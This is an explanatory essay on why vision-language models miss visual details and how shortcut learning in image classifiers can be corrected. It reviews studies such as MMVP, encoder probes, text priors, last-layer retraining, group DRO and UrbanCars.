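If a model's vision encoder turns two pictures into exactly the same numbers, no later reasoning can tell them apart better than chance. Suppose one picture has three bands and the other has two, and the model has to accept or reject the statement "there are three bands" for each. Because it receives the same numbers both times, it accepts with the same probability, p. It is right with probability p on the first picture and 1 − p on the second, so its average accuracy is (p + 1 − p)/2 = ½. Longer reasoning, a vote among many attempts or an instruction to look again leaves the average at one half, because none of these recovers the lost difference. Only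 new information from the original picture, such as a closer crop, can raise it.

By the same argument, if a share κ of the pairs in a test are identical after resizing, no model that depends only on the resized pictures can score above 1 − κ/2. If a tenth of the pairs are identical, the maximum score is 95%. But if two resized pictures differ at all, some possible model could tell them apart, so we can't infer what later stages can do from similarity alone.

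Cakiroglu and colleagues built 15 picture pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 10 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 20 for VisualPRM-8B, all open models. ("7B" means 7 billion parameters.) In every pair, the model received identical numbers for both pictures. None of 147 control attempts produced a match. For 18 of the pairs, the researchers also measured the model's internal scores at the moment of decision, which were exactly equal for both pictures.

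They then examined 20 configurations, each a released preprocessor with a stated picture size, all using bicubic resizing. The 17 that shrink the picture by a whole-number factor (two, three, four or six) allowed such pairs, and the three that shrink it by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5 did not. Four of the 20 configurations assumed sizes that the preprocessor would not use by default, so those results do not apply to its normal operation.

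Whenever a picture is shrunk, some patterns of brightness changes cancel out, because the smaller picture has fewer pixels. But a pattern is usable only if its changes are whole numbers no larger than 255, the greatest possible change in brightness. When bicubic resizing shrinks a picture by a factor of 1.5, a pattern that cancels out would have to include a change of at least 28 billion, unless it touched the picture's edge.

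This rules out the researchers' method of building pairs, but other pairs of pictures could still match after resizing. Resizing also rounds the weighted sums, so pictures with slightly different sums can become identical. Any reduction in size must produce some matches because there are fewer possible small pictures than large ones, though the original pictures in a match might look the same to a person.

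These experiments also do not measure how often resizing removes something important from an ordinary photograph. None of the 200 benchmark pictures had a size that the preprocessor would shrink by a whole-number factor, so the researchers had to resize them before adding the pattern. At the contrast used in the main tests, 48 of the 200 then gave matching pairs, and the marks were clearly legible in only 8. Compressing a picture as a JPEG before it reaches the model can also break the match. Some models shrink only pictures above a certain size.

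Small print on a distant sign is probably a more typical example of lost detail. Shrinking the image turns the letters into a few grey pixels, which may still differ between words, but too faintly for a real model to use.

Cakiroglu and colleagues tested whether a model could tell when it needed a closer look at a picture. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge 1,280 reasoning steps about ordinary benchmark pictures. Telling the model to re-examine the picture or letting it reason for longer made no measurable difference on average, and showing it the centre of the picture at a higher resolution made its judgements slightly worse. When the researchers used the results to pick the best of ten crops, the probability the model gave to the right verdict rose by 3.5 percentage points, so useful detail was available in some pictures. But no method that relied on the resized picture alone reliably improved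 on keeping the first answer.

### In the encoder

A search over pixels produced the altered strawberry image that an encoder represented almost exactly like a picture of a boy with a fish. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for similar matches between natural pictures.

The researchers used two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. CLIP learns from captioned pictures by giving each picture and its caption similar representations, and many open vision-language models rely on it. DINOv2 learns from pictures alone. The researchers compared two representations a and b by their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. From two large collections of pictures, they kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which they called CLIP-blind pairs.

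The researchers used DINOv2 to judge which pictures look different, which took less work than having a person do it. They then inspected the pairs themselves and wrote questions about details that CLIP seemed to miss, such as whether a dog faces left or right. CLIP may miss the direction because a caption like "a dog on the grass" fits both pictures, so the direction hardly helps to match pictures with captions.

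The resulting test, Multimodal Visual Patterns (MMVP), has 150 pairs of pictures and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the question correctly for both pictures, so random guessing between two options scores 25% on average. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures in every pair gets half the questions right but scores zero.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, which corresponds to between 91.4% and 95.7% of the pairs, depending on whether their mistakes fell in different pairs or the same ones. Of the models that Tong and colleagues tested in late 2023, only OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored above 25%, and GPT-4V scored more than 50 percentage points below people.

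*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) reports MMVP accuracies for six smaller open models, with 75% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 63% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 62% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, 55% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 53% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 51% for Idefics3-8B. These figures appear to count single questions, so guessing would give 50%, and they leave out answers that Zhang's program could not interpret. A model that is right on 75% of all the questions gets both questions right in 50% to 75% of the pairs, which is better than GPT-4V did in 2023 but well below people. None of the six is a leading commercial system, so these scores don't indicate how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. A high score from one of those models could also reflect training on the questions, which have been public since 2024.

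Tong and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that the encoder is at fault, which the low scores alone do not prove. They sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP-style encoders without a language model attached. Each encoder had to match two pictures with two short descriptions. OpenAI's original CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs correctly at its standard resolution, and the best of ten encoders matched 39.3%. More parameters and training data clearly helped with only two patterns, "colour and appearance" and "state and condition". No encoder scored above 26.7% on orientation.

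The vision-language models built on CLIP also tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP. For LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, the correlation with CLIP's performance across patterns was above 0.7. This suggests that the encoder may contribute to their failures, but there were only nine patterns, and some may be hard for any model.

The similarity threshold also has a weakness, because CLIP's similarity score compares one summary representation per picture, while LLaVA's language model receives 256 or more representations, one for each patch. Two pictures with a similarity of 0.95 may therefore differ more in their patch representations than in their summaries. MMVP also cannot measure how often CLIP fails on ordinary pictures, because its pairs come from a search for CLIP's failures.

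Tong and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the encoder. They trained versions of LLaVA on features from CLIP and DINOv2, added together in varying proportions.

| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pairs correct (%) | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

A mixture with 75% DINOv2 more than tripled the MMVP score but made the model worse at following instructions. To avoid this trade-off, the researchers kept the patch representations from both encoders and interleaved them in their original spatial order. MMVP accuracy then rose from 5.5% to 16.7%, and the instruction score rose slightly to 82.8. In the newer LLaVA-1.5, MMVP accuracy rose less, from 24.7% to 28.0%, and the instruction score fell from 84.7 to 82.7. Raising the resolution of the original LLaVA without changing its encoder increased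 MMVP accuracy only from 5.5% to 6.0%, which suggests that shrinking the pictures was not the main problem.

So the encoder matters, but the last row of the table is hard to explain by the encoder alone. Every pair was chosen so that DINOv2 represents its two pictures quite differently, yet the model that relied entirely on DINOv2 got only 13.4% of the pairs right. Either DINOv2 captures differences other than the ones in the questions, or the rest of the model fails to use what DINOv2 supplies.

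### After the encoder

Zhang measured how much a model's answer depends on the part of the picture that the question is about. One program picked out the main noun in the question and another located that object, and the experiment then blurred the region. The Visual Sensitivity Index compares the model's probabilities for the next word before the blur, P, with those after it, Q, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

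Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w))

The sum runs over the possible next words w. Zhang called a sample insensitive if its index was below 0.05. Suppose a model chooses between "yes" and "no" and initially gives "yes" a probability of 90%. If the blur lowers this to 80%, the index is about 0.04 and the sample counts as insensitive. A drop to 70% gives an index of about 0.12, which is above the threshold.

Zhang tested the six open models listed above on MMVP, POPE and HallusionBench. POPE's questions are about whether an object is in the picture, and HallusionBench includes charts and visual illusions. Between 40% and 97% of the samples were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models still made some use of the pictures. On 200 samples with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring only the relevant region left about 42% below the threshold, while blurring the whole picture left only 6%.

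Zhang trained a linear probe on each encoder to find out whether its representations contained information about the blur. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from a representation, in this case whether the picture was blurred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the results for 83 pictures on which Qwen3-VL-8B had been insensitive.

| Model | Probe detects the blur | Model's top answer changes |
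|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74% | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72% | 6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 79% | 11% |
| Idefics3-8B | 75% | 8% |

Zhang concludes that the encoders capture the information but that the models don't use it when producing an answer. The first claim is well supported if "the information" means the presence of a blur, but the second is harder to judge.

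An encoder could register that part of a picture is blurred without ever having registered the fact the question asks about, such as which way the dog was facing. A stronger experiment would train the probe to tell left-facing dogs from right-facing ones, then check whether the model gets the direction wrong when the probe gets it right.

An unchanged answer is also often correct. A blurred spoon may still look like a spoon, and if the picture has no spoon, blurring something else should not make the model report one. When Zhang ranked Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on POPE by sensitivity, the least sensitive fifth had an error rate of 10.5%, compared with zero for the most sensitive fifth. Insensitivity is a warning sign on POPE, but nearly nine in ten of the least sensitive answers were still right. On MMVP, the same model had a lower error rate in the least sensitive fifth (15%) than in the most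 sensitive fifth (25%).

The results in the table are also less dramatic than they look. Zhang chose the 83 pictures because Qwen3-VL-8B's output barely changed on them, so the selection largely explains its 2%. The other models' low rates are more informative, although models tend to be insensitive to the same samples. Zhang subtracts the second column from the first to get a "gap" of 0.66 to 0.71, but a probe that guessed at random would still give a gap of about 0.4 to 0.5. The probes were also right more often, 86% to 91% of the time, on samples where Qwen3-VL-8B was sensitive, so the blur was already harder to detect in the encoders on the insensitive samples.

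In some errors, the model appears not to have used the picture. Zhang shows six cases in which three models gave the same kind of wrong answer with over 99% confidence, such as denying that a clearly visible object was there. Blurring the relevant region made almost no difference. These cases are hand-picked extremes and have more than one possible explanation.

### Words that outweigh the picture

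A language model learns from text which words usually go together, and these associations can decide its answer before the picture has any effect. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a picture in which women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. Asked to complete the sentence "Some women are playing __ on the beach", the model writes "volleyball".

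This can happen even if the visual evidence has some influence. Suppose the text alone makes volleyball nine times as likely as soccer, and the visual evidence favours soccer by five to one. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 5 for volleyball, so the picture lowers the probability of volleyball from 90% to 64% without changing the answer. If the visual evidence favoured soccer by a hundred to one, the answer would be soccer, with a probability of 92%. When the picture is unclear, relying on the text may be the best policy, since volleyball is common on beaches.

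Fang and colleagues measured how strongly the text influenced the model by giving it the sentence without the picture. If the model preferred a wrong word, they calculated a score by dividing that word's probability by the sum of its probability and the right word's. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for "volleyball" and 0.2 for "soccer" give a score of 0.75. Across 2,839 sentences, all five models they tested (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 in two sizes) were less likely to complete a sentence correctly when its score was higher.

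To locate the failure, they took sentences that a model completed wrongly without the picture and asked it simple questions about each picture. They compared cases where the picture corrected the model with cases where the model kept its wrong word. The questions fell into three groups:

- whether the right activity was present ("Is soccer being played in the image?")
- who was doing what ("Are the women playing soccer?")
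- whether a misleading alternative was true ("Are the women playing volleyball?")

The table shows the percentage correct for the cases in which the model kept its wrong word, with the corrected cases in brackets.

| Model | Activity present | Who does what | Rejects the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9 (98.7) | 87.5 (94.4) | 16.1 (59.8) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1 (78.2) | 74.4 (89.4) | 25.6 (57.6) |
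| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4 (93.9) | 88.6 (95.8) | 25.0 (52.7) |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8 (95.4) | 83.8 (97.5) | 29.7 (61.1) |

Fang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models recognise the right activity but the text then overrides it, which would support Zhang's view that the loss comes after the encoder. A simpler possibility is that the models tend to answer "yes" regardless of the picture. The right answer to every question is "yes" in the first two groups and "no" in the third, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100, 100 and 0, which is not far from Gemma 3's results in the uncorrected cases. Such a model might detect women, soccer and volleyball in the picture without registering who is playing what, and that detail could have been lost in the encoder.

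The influence of text also suggests another explanation for one of Zhang's findings. Models tended to be insensitive to the same samples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang attributes this to all the encoders having learned from pictures paired with text, since models from different families share no other component. But their language models also all learned from text, and every model received the same questions. If the wording of a question makes one answer likely, it should make many models insensitive at once. Zhang argues against a fixed preference for certain answers because the same language models respond to changes in other pictures, but this does not rule out a preference that varies with the question. Repeating the experiment without pictures, as Fang and colleagues did with their sentences, would help separate the two explanations.

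### Representations that don't translate

Even without misleading text, the adapter may fail to pass on what the encoder represents. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that vision and language models organise their representations too differently for a simple conversion to work.

Researchers compared how similar two pictures are to a vision model with how similar their captions are to a language model. Two photographs of city buildings had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions, one about red double-decker buses and the other about a spire at night, had a similarity of only 0.44. Two captions about a small bird on a branch had a similarity of 0.97, while their photographs had a similarity of −0.06. An adapter that kept all the distances between pictures would therefore put some captions in the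 wrong place.

Suppose an encoder represents three objects as 1, 2 and 3, and the language model represents the same objects as (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2). An adapter that has learned a straight-line rule from the first two objects converts x into (x, 1), so it turns the third into (3, 1) instead of (3, 2). A more flexible adapter could memorise the right conversion for the third object, but only if its training included that object.

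Gideoni and colleagues tested this by training LLaVA-1.5-7B after removing a few concepts, such as pizza and umbrellas, from its paired pictures and text. They replaced its usual CLIP encoder with one trained only to classify ImageNet pictures. That encoder could already recognise the removed objects, and the language model could already use the words for them. The combined model named them in 21.5% of test pictures, versus 87.3% when its training data included them. In smaller models that generate captions, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

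The model sometimes kept the visual difference even when it failed to name the object. It described a pizza as a large, round pie with a crust, which counted as a failure because the word "pizza" was missing. But it also described a woman with an umbrella as having a colourful kite, which was plainly wrong. The experiment shows that the encoder can capture a difference without the model producing the right word. It doesn't show how common this is in normal use, where the paired training data would include pizzas and umbrellas, and where CLIP has already learned from captions. A LLaVA model with CLIP and normal training named the objects 95.3% of the time.

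To connect the theory with familiar failures, the researchers trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their encoders. The more closely an encoder's measure of similarity between things matched the language model's, the better the results tended to be on MMVP and three other tests of simple visual questions. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that improving the match would remove the failures. Training with captions could also explain the correlation, since it may make an encoder both more similar to a language model and better at capturing the details needed to answer the questions.

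This finding seems to conflict with the mixing experiment, in which MMVP scores improved as DINOv2, an encoder trained without text, replaced part of CLIP. Both results make sense if a model needs an encoder that keeps the relevant detail and an adapter that can translate it for the language model. DINOv2 would then supply details that CLIP lacks, but in a form that is harder for the language model to use. That would explain why the best mixture contained some of each encoder, and why the model followed instructions less well as DINOv2's share grew. It would also mean that a failure can't always be traced to the encoder alone or to the later stages alone, because whether a visual detail survives can depend on how well the encoder's representation suits the language model.

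## What happens when the features a model uses are changed

If a model fails because of the features it uses, changing those features should make it fail less often. Two such changes have partly worked. Adversarial training made networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, and a second encoder helped a vision-language model tell similar pictures apart. Researchers have tested remedies for shortcuts mostly on datasets such as Waterbirds, where they know what the shortcut is. Because the remedies change different parts of a model, their results also help locate the fault.

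### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features from the layer below. Replacing the last layer therefore cannot help the network distinguish inputs that have the same feature values. If replacing it fixes a failure, the layers below must already have been computing the features the task needs.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and then replaced only its last layer. They fitted the new layer on a small set of held-out pictures, made up of all those showing the rarest combination of bird and background and an equal number of each other combination. They did this ten times with different random selections and averaged the weights. The lowest accuracy for any combination rose from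 74.9% to 92.9%.

The researchers also found that the network's scores were close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a gull adds 2 to the "waterbird" score, a lake adds 3 and a forest subtracts 3. The gull scores 5 on the lake and −1 in the forest, so the network gets the forest image wrong. If the new layer cuts the background's weight to a third, the scores become 3 and 1, and both answers are right.

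Another experiment removed the background from the test pictures without changing the networks. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on four versions of the data.

| Training pictures | Tested on normal backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
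| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had never trained on a waterbird on land, yet it recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as a network trained only on grey. It had learned the intended feature but gave it too little weight. The network in the last row had no backgrounds to learn a shortcut from, yet its worst-group accuracy on normal pictures was only 75.2%, so low worst-group accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a network uses a shortcut.

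All these networks had first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, and they may have learned the intended feature there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from random parameters on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a 0 or a 1 above a picture that was harder to recognise. When the digit always matched the label, the networks relied on the digit and scored zero on the worst group. A new last layer could still classify the lower picture accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It was less accurate with cars and trucks, unless the upper digit had failed to match the label in at least 1% of the training pictures.

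A shortcut can therefore prevent a network from learning the intended feature properly, but in these tests that happened only when the shortcut was perfect and much simpler than that feature. This agrees with the proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar, which requires a nearly perfect correlation. They point out that last-layer retraining assumes the network has learned both features, and that nobody has yet justified this assumption in theory.

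Retraining the last layer did much less to reduce reliance on texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on repainted pictures, the network's shape preference rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. Even allowing for the doubts about this measure, most of the preference seems to come from the earlier layers.

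### Giving rare groups more weight

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples. Group DRO minimises

max over g of E[loss | group g]

where each group g is a combination of a label and a spurious feature, such as waterbirds on land. Suppose one rule has a loss of 0.1 on 99% of the examples and 3.0 on the remaining 1%, while another has a loss of 0.3 on both groups. Ordinary training prefers the first rule, because its average loss is about 0.13. Group DRO prefers the second, because its worst loss is 0.3 instead of 3.0.

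During training, the method gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. This has no effect on a network that has memorised every training picture, because its loss is close to zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined the method with strong penalties on large network weights, or stopped training early.

Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains one network, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second network with those examples counted several times. The list is useful if the first network has learned the shortcut and has not yet memorised the exceptions. The method doesn't require group labels for the training examples.

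Waterbirds has 4,795 training pictures, and 240 of them show a bird on the background that is unusual for its kind. If the first network classified birds by background alone, those 240 would be its only mistakes. Counting each of them 19 times would make the two backgrounds about equally common for each kind of bird, so the background would no longer predict the label. Counting each of them 50 times would make them 72% of the weighted examples, and a network could then learn to associate each kind of bird with its unusual background.

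Kirichenko and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets: the birds, the celebrity photographs, the sentence pairs and a collection of online comments. The task for the comments is to detect toxic ones, and the groups depend on which religion, gender or other identity a comment mentions. The last four columns give the percentage correct in the worst group.

| Method | Group labels required | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Comments |
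|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | On validation data, to choose settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | On validation data, to choose settings and fit the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Group DRO | On training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

Just Train Twice closes most of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on every dataset except the sentence pairs, where it closes a little over half. Last-layer retraining does about as well as group DRO on the other three datasets while using far fewer group labels. It has an advantage over Just Train Twice because it fits the last layer on the validation data, which Just Train Twice uses only to choose settings.

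An even simpler method discards training pictures until all the groups are the same size, then trains in the ordinary way. The rarest group in Waterbirds has 56 pictures, so this leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 training pictures, but worst-group accuracy was 89.1%. The network had already trained on ImageNet, and apparently it needed few pictures of birds to learn which of its features to use. Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a later study in which features from ordinary training were highly competitive with features from group DRO. If group DRO worked mainly by teaching a network better features, the features it produced should have been clearly better.

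### When nobody has labelled the groups

Someone has to suspect a shortcut before anyone can label the groups. In the chest X-rays, a developer who hadn't noticed the metal tokens would have had no reason to record where they were.

Spurious correlations are harder to correct in small datasets. If a hospital has 200 scans and 5% of them break the correlation, a balanced set can include only ten exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods under scarce data and strong spurious correlations because safety-critical fields often face both.

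Methods that train without group labels usually still depend on them. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, practically every method in this literature uses group-labelled data to choose its settings. A researcher who tries 50 versions of Just Train Twice and keeps the one with the best worst-group accuracy is using knowledge of how the test will differ from the training data. The result shows how well the method can do when somebody knows what will go wrong. It is much weaker evidence of how the method would handle a shift that nobody expected, which is when a developer would most want a method without labels.

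When colour and shape both match every label, as with the lemons and red balls, working out which feature the task needs requires knowledge from outside the training set. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a general result of this kind, in which two causal models produce the same training data but differ in which feature will remain reliable.

Methods without labels rely on an assumption instead. Just Train Twice assumes that networks learn the spurious feature faster than the intended one. LaBonte and Muthukumar count this among the assumptions that lack theoretical support. If the intended feature is easier to learn, the first network's mistakes will consist largely of unusual or mislabelled examples, and the second network's training will give those examples the most weight.

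### Editing the training pictures

Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, usually with the same labels. By choosing the alterations, the developer decides what the model should ignore. If a developer adds a mirror image of every lemon and labels it "lemon", the network learns that left and right are irrelevant to lemons. Mirroring would make training worse if the model had to learn which way a dog is facing. With letters, it would turn a "b" into a "d" that is still labeled "b".

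Augmentation can reduce both kinds of mismatch at once. If a developer pastes the cows and camels onto random backgrounds, the background no longer predicts the label. Responding to the background then doesn't improve a network's accuracy, which reduces excessive sensitivity. The network also has to use the animal to get the label right, which reduces excessive invariance.

Tramèr and colleagues use a small mathematical example to show that augmentation can also prevent the excessive invariance caused by training against large changes. In a simplified version with two features, the first is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and it matches the label almost always in the cleaned-up training data but only about half the time elsewhere. If a model is trained to withstand changes of up to 0.99 in each feature, it learns to use the second feature, because a change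 of that size can reverse the sign of the first but not the second. The model then passes the robustness test while ignoring the feature that defines the label.

If the developer randomises the second feature in the training data, this solution no longer works. No model can then be accurate and also withstand changes of 0.99. This is the right outcome, because changes that large can alter the true label. It fits the results on handwritten digits, where the small rotations and shifts that brought networks closer to people's labels also made them less able to withstand large changes to the pixels.

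A badly chosen augmentation worsens the feature selection it was meant to improve. Randomly changing the colours in training images may help a network recognise cars, but it would teach a fruit sorter to ignore the colour difference between a ripe lemon and a lime.

Background replacement usually needs software to cut out the animal or repaint the scene, and the software sometimes damages the animal too. An edited picture might keep the label "cow" after the editor has removed half the cow. Alavi calculates how many such mistakes a simple linear classifier can tolerate. Let p be the probability that the intended feature matches the label, and let R be the sum of the log odds of all the shortcuts that the edits have not randomised. The classifier gets every group right, as long as the intended feature itself is intact, if the share of faulty edits is below

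δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

where σ turns log odds back into a probability. Suppose p is 98% and one remaining shortcut matches the label 95% of the time. Then δ* = (0.98 − 0.95)/0.96, or about 3%. If the edits randomise that shortcut as well, R is zero, σ(R) is ½, and the limit rises to 50%.

The limit can disappear entirely when the data contain no exceptions to the shortcuts. If the intended feature and the remaining shortcuts always match the label, one faulty edit can make a linear classifier drop the intended feature, provided it trains long enough to fit that edit. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. One genuine exception to the shortcuts would have restored some weight to the intended feature, so ordinary messy data are safer in this respect.

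Alavi also proposes a method that looks for shortcuts without group labels. It uses the model's mistakes to identify possible shortcuts, edits pictures accordingly, and keeps the edits that change the model's score more than an irrelevant edit does. With a ready-made library of exact edits, the method beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and one other benchmark. When software had to generate the edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits. The library was built around the benchmarks' shortcuts, so the better result again depends on knowing the shortcuts in advance.

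### When one shortcut replaces another

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, but ordinary pictures can contain many. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. City cars usually appear in places like alleys, next to objects such as fire hydrants, and country cars on places like forest roads, next to animals such as cows. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, and neither matches in only 0.25%. Li and colleagues report that methods designed to reduce reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other.

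They also found a shortcut that nobody had added deliberately. Many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently from the factories that sell them. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test pictures, a ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. CLIP, which was trained on far more varied pictures from the web, also improved on cartons, by 12 to 16 points.

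The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures gives mixed evidence about whether one feature replaces another. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points with the watermark, more than the ordinary network's, which suggests that a network that relied less on texture relied more on the watermark. But its accuracy over all the classes fell by 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the ordinary network. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

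Alavi's linear model may explain why fixing one shortcut can make some errors more common. Each feature adds its log odds to the score if it points to the right label and subtracts them if it doesn't. Suppose the car's shape is right 90% of the time, so its log odds are ln 9, or 2.20. The background and the object are each right 95% of the time, so their log odds are each ln 19, or 2.94. The table shows the scores for cars whose shape points to the right label. A positive score means the answer is right.

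| | No edits | Object randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background, usual object | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Unusual background, usual object | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Usual background, unusual object | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both unusual | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Randomising the object makes the classifier wrong about cars with an unusual background and a usual object, which it used to get right because the object cancelled out the misleading background. The worst score in the column still improves, from −3.69 to −0.75, and Alavi proves that in this model worst-group accuracy never falls as the edits cover more shortcuts. The edits don't always have to cover every shortcut. If the car's shape were right 96% of the time, its strength would be 3.18, enough to outweigh either shortcut alone.

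In this example the weight on the background never changed. An experimenter who measured only the errors on unusual backgrounds might conclude that the classifier had come to rely more on the background, when it had only lost the evidence from the object. In real networks, the weight on the background may also increase. Gradient starvation predicts that when a dominant feature disappears, the network will rely more on the features it had suppressed, and some of those may be shortcuts too.

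Alavi's simulations closely matched the theory when every training example was edited, but when half were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. Deep networks also showed the predicted pattern of gains and losses. The theory assumes that the features are independent once the label is fixed, which is true of UrbanCars by design but unlikely to hold for most photographs. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a remedy for several shortcuts in transformers but leaves open how shortcuts interact.

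### Training on human judgements of similarity

Group labels and edits both require somebody to name a feature that should not matter. People can also show what matters to them without naming it. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well. If s₁₂ is the similarity a model computes between pictures 1 and 2, and so on, one can define the model's probability of choosing picture 3 as

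e^(s₁₂) / (e^(s₁₂) + e^(s₁₃) + e^(s₂₃))

and train it to make the same choices as people. Given a lemon, a lime and a yellow ball, a model that compares only colours will pick the lime. Most people would probably pick the ball, and training on their answers would reduce the weight of colour relative to whatever lemons and limes have in common. The ugly duckling theorem leaves such weights undetermined, and these judgements are one way to supply them.

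In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) used judgements of this kind to train a teacher model to imitate people, then transferred the structure of its representations to other pretrained vision models. They argue that people organise concepts from fine distinctions to broad ones, and that ordinary vision models don't capture all of these levels. The adjusted models matched people's similarity judgements better, including a new set at several levels, and generalised better to changed conditions.

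This is encouraging evidence that part of the gap between people and models comes from how features are weighted. But it covers only the kinds of difference that people were asked to judge. A model can agree with people about lemons, limes and balls and still change its answer when someone alters every pixel slightly, or represent a patch of noise as a lemon. The judgements also bring in people's habits, which are not the right standard for every task.

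### When the discarded feature was useful

All the remedies that Kirichenko and colleagues compared had a drawback. Last-layer retraining lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on the online comments, with each group weighted by its share of the training data. On a simplified ImageNet with nine classes, retraining the last layer on a mixture of normal pictures and pictures with swapped backgrounds slightly lowered accuracy on the normal pictures. According to the researchers, this happened because the background in those pictures did help to identify the object.

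Removing one feature can also damage another. *The Clever Hans Mirage* cites recent work on penalties that discourage a model from using a spurious feature. When that feature is entangled with a useful one, the penalty can suppress both.

Whether changing the features is worthwhile depends on how often the correlation will fail in use. The shape rule for cows and camels was right about 90 of every 100 animals, so replacing the background rule with it helps only if fewer than 90 in 100 animals will be on their usual ground, or if errors on animals found elsewhere are more serious than other errors.
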